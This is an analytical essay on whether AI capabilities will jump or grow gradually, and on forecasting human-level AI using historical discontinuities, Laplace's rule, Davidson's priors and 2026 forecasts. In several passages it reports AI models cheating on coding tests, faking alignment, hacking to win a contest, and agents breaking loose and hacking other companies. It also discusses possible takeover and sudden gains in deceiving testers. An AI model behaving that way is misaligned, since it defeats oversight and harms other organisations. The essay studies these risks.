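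At layer 36, the measurements were nearly conclusive evidence that one more layer wouldn't start a self-sustaining reaction. The neutron count has to pass through 10 and 100 times its starting value before it can grow without limit, so if a self-sustaining reaction had been near, the count would certainly have shown a sign of it. The value of s in the extended fossil formula was therefore practically 1, as it is in few other cases.

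The physicists' design estimates were less reliable. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Well before the critical layer, the team had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they checked the pile daily. A team that trusted its estimates and started measuring only near the expected size would have passed the threshold without knowing it.

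The change was abrupt in that one extra layer made the difference between a reaction that died out and one that kept growing, but the growth itself was slow. When Fermi's team removed all the cadmium, k was only about 1.0006 and the intensity took about a minute to double. About 1% of the neutrons from fission come out late, some by as much as a minute, which slows the growth. Physicists had measured this delay beforehand, so they knew they would have time to push the cadmium back in.

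### Who could read the curve

The smooth curve was useful only to people who knew the theory and had access to the measurements. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the government was negotiating the construction of a $350 million plant based on the pile before anyone had shown that the pile would work. Most other people couldn't see the data and learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, so progress that a historian can now plot as gradual was sudden for them.

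Outsiders are in a similar position when an AI company redacts its most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A bigger difficulty is that even insiders have no theory like Fermi's for most dangerous AI capabilities, so a smooth curve doesn't show them whether there is a threshold or where it is.

### Counting past jumps

Fission is one case, and people remember it because it was dramatic. The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how common such jumps are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

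For each trend, the researchers extended the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend.

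Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge and the eight events in this table.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
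| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed trend. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. The figure of 7,000 years assumes that progress compounds. If explosives had improved by the same amount each year, the jump would equal about three million years of progress. The *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from 400 years to between 11 and 13 if ship sizes were growing faster and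 faster, as the Royal Navy's seemed to be.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons didn't clearly make explosions cheaper. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### Thresholds in other technologies

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that some of these jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles per hour, so if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners.

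The missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first successful crossing was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace argues that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

Several other jumps also came after measurable progress. Neutron multiplication was rising before the bomb, and the second transatlantic telegraph cable followed a first that had worked for about a month. In 1986, researchers found a material that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, the highest temperature that theory seemed to allow. In 1987, a related material set a record by superconducting at over 90 kelvin.

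The Paris Gun may be an exception. Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun for some time but hadn't thought it worthwhile, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. If so, the altitude record jumped because the German army wanted something new, and nobody could have learned that by measuring artillery. A developer could similarly cause a jump in AI capabilities by deciding to spend far more on a training run.

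So at least five of the ten events had a possible warning sign, but we know which measures to check only because we know what happened. An observer in 1910 who tracked every technology that might cross the Atlantic would also have tracked many that never did.

### What ten smooth years prove

The 38 trends averaged about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. This figure averages the trends' separate rates, so a trend with decades of data counts as much as one with millennia. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But it studied some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed some jumps. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

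Suppose jumps happen at random at a constant rate of r a year. The chance of t years without one is then

P(no jump in t years) = e^(−rt)

One hypothesis is that AI jumps as rarely as the average trend, 0.001 times a year. Another is that it jumps 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years. Ten years without a jump are 99% likely under the first and 61% likely under the second, so they favour the first by a factor of only about 1.6. The last column of the table assumes that the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start.

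| Smooth years | Chance if jumps are rare | Chance if jumps come every 20 years | Factor in favour of "rare" | Chance of a jump in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 61% | 1.6 | 16% |
| 30 | 97% | 22% | 4.3 | 8% |
| 60 | 94% | 5% | 19 | 3% |

Modern AI is too recent to reach the bottom rows. Ten measures that were all smooth for ten years would give a factor of over 100 if they were independent, but AI benchmarks aren't independent because they test the same models.

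A calendar year may also be the wrong unit for a field that moves as fast as AI. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If AI set a new record every month, that rate would imply an 82% chance of at least one jump in ten years, compared with 1% at a rate of 0.001 jumps a year. The higher figure is surely too high, because records in the historical trends were usually much more than a month apart, which left more room for a jump between them. But the gap shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the historical average is applied.

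Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular in 2012 by winning an image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

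These results are less reassuring than they look, because measuring a jump in years sets a very high bar in a fast-moving field. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every eight months. A ten-year jump would then be 15 doublings at once, a roughly 33,000-fold increase. If a new model raised that length overnight from tasks that take an expert an hour to tasks that take a thousand hours, or about six months of full-time work, it would be less than seven years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate jump.

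In 15 of the 38 historical trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace cautions that this pattern was a quick observation. If it holds up, someone who sees a jump in AI should expect further rapid progress.

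Nor does a smooth record show that a capability is far away, since Fermi's smooth curve was heading towards zero.

### The case that no alarm will come

In his essay, Yudkowsky predicts that there will be signs but that every one will be open to argument, so people will keep waiting for a clearer one. He cites a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish.

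He also argues that experts' doubts about AI are weak evidence. The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts know less. They also judge a problem by how hard it is with today's tools, although researchers will soon have better ones. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

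This argument is about a likelihood ratio. Suppose most experts would say "decades away" with 95% probability if human-level AI were decades away, and with 80% probability if it were two years away. Hearing them say so would reduce the odds that it is two years away by a factor of only about 1.2. But Yudkowsky's examples can't establish the 80% figure, because he chose famous mistakes made when the technology was about to arrive. We would also need to know how often experts changed their minds in time, as Fermi did within weeks once there was something to measure.

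In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even real warnings may achieve little. By then, Anthropic's models had cheated on coding problems and pretended to share their developers' aims, and an OpenAI model had hacked its way to winning a security contest, but they describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". They also argue that an AI's effects needn't grow in proportion to its ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, any disaster mild enough to serve as a warning would come from a weaker AI, so people might blame the terrorist who used it, or conclude that the remedy is a smarter AI.

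Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) add examples from 2026 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post marking the book's anniversary. They write that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model, and that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the company had suggested.

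These incidents support the claim that warnings can reach the public late, but because they are themselves warnings, they don't support the idea that dangerous AI will arrive without any. The "collective shrug" also looks dated. In September, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that AI pioneers and executives were warning of a rapid "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky had expected that even after very blatant signs, people would at first say only that human-level AI might be 10 or 15 years away. By late 2026, prominent researchers were publicly discussing one or two years. That is compatible with his argument if human-level AI is that close, but if it isn't, he underestimated how early people would speak up.

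Experts still disagree, however. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several forecasters who now expect much faster progress, but also includes a section on the many sceptics. If experts would probably still disagree two years before human-level AI, their disagreement now is little reason to think that it is more than two years away.

### The case for weaker versions first

Grace's data support a different expectation, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has defended for years. Before anyone builds an AI that does something very well, someone will probably build one that does it slightly worse. Companies compete to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to leave a large, easy improvement undiscovered for long. In 2018, Christiano made this more precise by predicting that the world economy would double over a four-year period, which would be hard to miss, before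 it first doubled within a single year.

A common objection is that humans took over the planet although our brains resemble those of chimpanzees, so a small change in a mind can have enormous effects. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could improve suddenly as a side effect. AI developers do aim for useful abilities, and will already have made the easier improvements.

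The historical trends fit this answer. AI Impacts distinguished between features of a product, such as a ship's size, and measures close to its main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can process in a day. Trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.3 for trends in measures of purpose. But the second group had only six trends, and the counts include jumps the researchers weren't confident about. AI developers also don't aim for every ability that matters. Few are trying to build a model that deceives its testers, so that ability could still improve suddenly as a side effect of other training.

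Both sides can accept Fermi's curve as a model, but they disagree about whether weaker versions of a dangerous AI will be noticeable enough, and arrive early enough, for people to act.

The cyber tests of 2026 support Christiano on the first point, because models broke into a weakly defended network months before any model broke into the hardest one. On the second point, he has become much more worried. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano called for a pause after METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and that he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. So someone who expects gradual progress can still think there is very little time left.

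A simple calculation shows why. If ability doubles every T months, a version one tenth as capable comes before the full version by

lead time = T × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × T

The lead is about 27 months using the AI Security Institute's earlier doubling time for cyber tasks, eight months, and about 16 months using its later one, 4.7 months. If progress then doubles in speed again, the lead falls to about eight months. If a developer kept the weaker version to itself for six of those months, everyone else would have about two months' notice.

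## Decades of AI research without human-level AI

AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and one of its main aims from the start was to build a machine that could match human intelligence. Seventy years later, nobody has built one. This record is direct evidence about human-level AI, whereas a failed benchmark or a training run without surprises is only the absence of a warning sign. People who think human-level AI is far off often cite the record, arguing that if decades of effort haven't been enough, a few more years probably won't be either.

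### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that before the first day every chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software products. We get the same answer if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and calculate the fraction of days with a sunrise.

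If each year of AI research is a trial and the first n have failed, the rule gives

P(success next year) = 1 / (n + 2)

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or 80%. That left a 20% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036.

But the same rule gave a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Someone who started with a realistic expectation would therefore have ended up with a figure below 20% after the same 64 years without success.

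The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% if a trial lasts a year, 99% if it lasts a month, and 83% if it lasts two years. The same reasoning would lead someone who sees a month-old building to expect it to stand for about another month.

### A more realistic starting point

In 2021, Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, generalised the rule to fix these problems. He was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he defined human-level AI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His version has four inputs:

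- the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how quickly failures lower that chance
- the start date, before which failures don't count
- the definition of a trial, such as a year of research

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

P(success on next trial) = v / (v/f + n)

This is what we would get by counting if we had already seen v successes in v/f imaginary trials. Laplace's rule is the special case with f = 1/2 and v = 1. When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

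m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson used central values of f = 1/300 and v = 1 and treated each year since 1956 as a trial. Before any failures, the chance of success within 16 years is 16/315, or 5.1%. After 64 failures, it is 16/379, or 4.2%. Halving the original 5.1% would take 315 years of failure, until 2271.

The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures in a row | Success within 16 years, before any failures | Success within 16 years, after 64 failures |
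|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 98% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The failures count heavily only against expectations that made them surprising. They are strong evidence against Laplace's rule, which gave them a 1.5% chance, but someone who started at 1/1,000 expected them and has learned almost nothing from them. Davidson therefore concludes that anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on other evidence.

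The failures also did little to settle disagreements. Before any failures, someone who chose 1/50 gave a chance about 46 times as high as someone who chose 1/3,000. After 64 years of failures, their chance was still about 24 times as high.

### Choosing the inputs

The first-trial probability matters a lot, but Davidson admits that the available justifications for it are weak. He looked at four kinds of comparable achievement and thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then adjusted for the failures that such a list leaves out. His cautious estimate was a 25% chance of success within a century (f = 1/300), and his optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within 50 years (f of about 1/50).

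The other three comparisons suggested somewhat similar values. Well-known mathematical conjectures had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that f should be below about 1/130. If f were above 1/100, the same reasoning applied to other technologies might predict an implausible number of revolutions every decade. Davidson combined these by judgement and chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that different comparisons would greatly change the conclusion.

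The number of virtual successes, v, measures how firmly someone holds the initial estimate, f. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance for the next year to 1/110 when v is 10, 1/200 when v is 1, and 1/1,100 when v is 0.1. A small v suits someone who thinks the problem must be either very easy or very hard, since early failures would then largely rule out "easy". Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With f = 1/300, the forecast for 2036 varies only between 3.6% and 4.2% across that range.

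The start date affects the forecast less than one might expect. A sceptic might start counting in 5000 BC, because humans have always wanted to avoid work. Counting every year equally from then lowers the 4.2% to 0.22%. But people in ancient Egypt were not seriously trying to build AI. When Davidson weighted each year by how fast technology was progressing, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only about 140 modern ones, and the forecast was 3.1%.

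A later start date raises the forecast more. With f = 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises it from 12% to 19%, because it removes 44 failures from the count. The year 2000 is defensible because that is roughly when a computer as powerful as the human brain first became affordable to someone with a billion dollars. But people can abuse this input by deciding after every disappointment that serious attempts have only just begun, so that past failures never lower their forecast.

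### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI is a bigger attempt than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort the problem needs, so going from 100 units of effort to 200 seems about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

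Publications on AI had been growing by about 11% a year, while the research workforce in the United States had historically grown by 4.3%. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.6 typical years. The 64 years of failure become about 164, the 16 years to 2036 become about 41, and the forecast rises from 4% to 8%. The forecast rises even though both numbers grew by the same factor because, with f = 1/300, the extra years of failure lower it only slightly, while the extra years to 2036 raise it a lot.

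Computing power had grown even faster. On Davidson's central assumptions, the 16 years to 2036 count as about 37 typical years of research if the most expensive AI system in 2036 costs $100 million to train, and about 69 if it costs $100 billion. This raises the forecast to about 10%. His central estimate with this kind of trial was 15%, partly because he also gave half the weight to models with a late start date. These models assume that human-level AI was impossible until developers could afford to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks while they fixed its faults. Developers had passed that point only shortly before 2020, so these models include almost no failures.

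### Letting the failures choose between rules

Someone who doesn't know which rule is right can give each one a weight and use Bayes' rule to update the weights after each failure. For example, someone in 1956 might have given equal weight to Laplace's rule and to f = 1/300. The chance of 64 failures is 1.5% under Laplace's rule and 82% under f = 1/300, so by 2020 the weight on Laplace's rule would have fallen from 50% to about 2%. The combined forecast for 2036 would then be 4.5%, compared with 12% if the weights had stayed equal.

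The failures mainly discredit rules that gave high estimates. They can't make a low estimate much lower, and they do much less to separate moderate rules. If rules of 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weights, the failures shift those weights only to 39% and 61%.

One of the rival hypotheses can be that human-level AI is impossible. It implies failure every year, so it becomes more probable with each year that passes without success. If its probability starts at 20% and the alternative is f = 1/300, it reaches only 23% after 64 years. If the alternative is f = 1/10, it reaches 67%, because 64 years of failure are much less likely under that alternative. Beyond a certain point, greater initial optimism therefore lowers the forecast, and the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 5.9% for someone who started at 1/10, compared with 7.9% for someone who started at 1/50.

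Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036. It put weight on all three kinds of trial and 10% on human-level AI being impossible. His cautious inputs gave 1% and his aggressive ones 18%.

### Objections to the model

The idea of a first trial can become absurd. For computing power, Davidson's first trial is an increase in spending from $1 to $1.01 in 1956, and nobody has an opinion about the chance that the extra cent would have produced human-level AI. He can reply that f is only a convenient label for beliefs about longer periods. With v = 1, an f of 1/300 for yearly trials implies a 25% chance of success in a century and a 50% chance in 299 years, and people can at least argue about those figures. But the choice of f still rests on judgements about a handful of other technologies, so it shouldn't be treated as data.

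Research discoveries also build on one another, so they aren't independent draws, and the chance of success was surely far lower in 1957 than in 2007. The basic model has the chance falling over that period instead. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several separate tasks. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in the later ones. The forecast for 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

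Those versions assume that nobody knows how many tasks are left. Suppose we knew that three unrelated tasks remained, and that researchers had worked on each since 1956 without success. Even Laplace's generous rule would then give each task a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, and all three together only a 0.8% chance. The estimate can therefore depend far more on which tasks remain than on how long people have tried.

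A more basic problem is that failure doesn't always make success on the next trial less likely. If we search a house for lost keys, each empty room lowers the chance that the keys are in the house but raises the chance that they are in the next room. Davidson considered an AI version of this, which spreads an 80% chance of success evenly over 20 tenfold increases in computing power, from the brain-sized system to an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Each tenfold increase starts with a 4% chance. After ten failures, the chance that the next one succeeds is 4/60, or 6.7%, although the chance of success anywhere in the range has fallen from 80% to 67%. So the same failures can make success soon less likely or more likely, depending on whether we think the search has an end.

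The most serious objection is that the model leaves out visible progress. Its only evidence about results is that nobody has succeeded yet, so it can't distinguish a field that is stuck from one that is nearly finished. Davidson left progress out deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with other evidence. He also acknowledged that the approach works poorly for events with clear precursors. For example, we can rule out a large city on Mars next year without the model, because people would have to send many rockets there first. For such events, he suggested using the model to predict when the precursors will appear.

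He did allow for one null observation of this kind. Someone who thought the AI systems of 2020 were too weak to reach human level within five years could count the years to 2025 as failures in advance. Doing so lowered his overall estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, mainly because it left 11 years instead of 16 in which human-level AI could arrive.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Davidson's figures are now out of date, but we can update the simplest version. With f = 1/300 and 70 failed years, the chance of human-level AI in 2027 is 1 in 370, and the chance before 2029 is about 0.5%. This model counts 2026 only as one more failed year, regardless of what happened during it.

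Forecasters who looked at those events drew the opposite conclusion. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts, now based partly on how much AI was speeding up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

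Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run, and another the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated.

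Those extrapolations aren't independent, since several rely on data from one company. The acceleration had also surprised the group. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress in November by a factor of 1.7, the figure the group now infers from METR's work. Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why their model had been wrong. An error that large is a good reason to change the forecast, but also to trust the new one less.

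Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives more weight to the possibility that progress will run into limits. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) put his chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, compared with over 50% for Kokotajlo, and Erdil's median date for full automation at 2040. They mainly disagree about whether AI could keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power, so that each improvement led to the next and years of progress took months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could.

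Even Erdil's forecast is far above the simple rule's. Evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 46 to move from 0.5% to 20%. For Lifland and colleagues, it would have to multiply them by roughly 200 to 700 to move from 1 in 370 to between 35% and 65%. If we start instead from the estimate based on computing power, about 1% a year, the factors fall to 12 for Erdil and about 50 to 180 for Lifland and colleagues. These comparisons are rough, and if anything they understate the evidence required, because AI that surpasses every expert is a stricter target than the one Davidson chose.

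A factor of 46 would be plausible if progress like that of 2026 was almost certain to appear in the last two years before human-level AI and had only about a 2% chance of appearing in any other two-year period. AI had not sped up its own development on this scale in any of the 35 earlier two-year periods since 1956. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of up to about 9% per period, so by itself it supports a factor of about 12. Justifying a larger factor requires an argument about how AI research works, which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about.

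### When reasonable people start in different places

More argument doesn't always bring people closer to agreement about AI. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experienced forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The forecasters' median was 5% and the experts' was 25%. The organisers had them share their reasoning and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25% and the forecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case, and their views still didn't converge.

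The essay's explanation is that the arguments were weak, so people were right to stay close to beliefs they had formed from a lifetime of other evidence. Stronger evidence would move them further. If both groups saw evidence that multiplied the odds by 10, the group at 5% would move to 34% and the group at 25% to 77%. If it multiplied the odds by 100, they would reach 84% and 97%, close enough to count as agreement for most purposes.

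Some people did change their minds quickly in 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), after watching AI's progress in mathematics and similar fields, he expects it by 2030. He was reacting to new results, whereas the tournament participants mostly had each other's arguments.

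Waiting until the end of 2028 would provide only weak evidence about which forecast is better. If AI hasn't surpassed every expert by then, that will favour Erdil's forecast of 20% over a forecast of 50% by a factor of only 1.6, because this outcome had an 80% chance under his forecast and a 50% chance under the other. If companies slow down in the meantime, it will favour his forecast even less, since Kokotajlo's assumes that they don't.

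People who have to decide before then can check whether the disagreement affects their decision. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile if the chance of such AI before 2029 is above 5%. Erdil and Kokotajlo should both take it. Someone who trusts only the simple rule should not, but giving even 9% weight to a forecast of 50% would raise their estimate to 5%. It is therefore important to choose the weight carefully, because otherwise whoever makes the boldest prediction determines the decision. A forecaster's record can help set the weight, although a few right or wrong predictions are weak evidence.

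According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a serious plan whichever of their probabilities is right. But other decisions, such as whether to pause AI development, do depend on the remaining gap between those probabilities. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo's group wants the whole industry to pause now.
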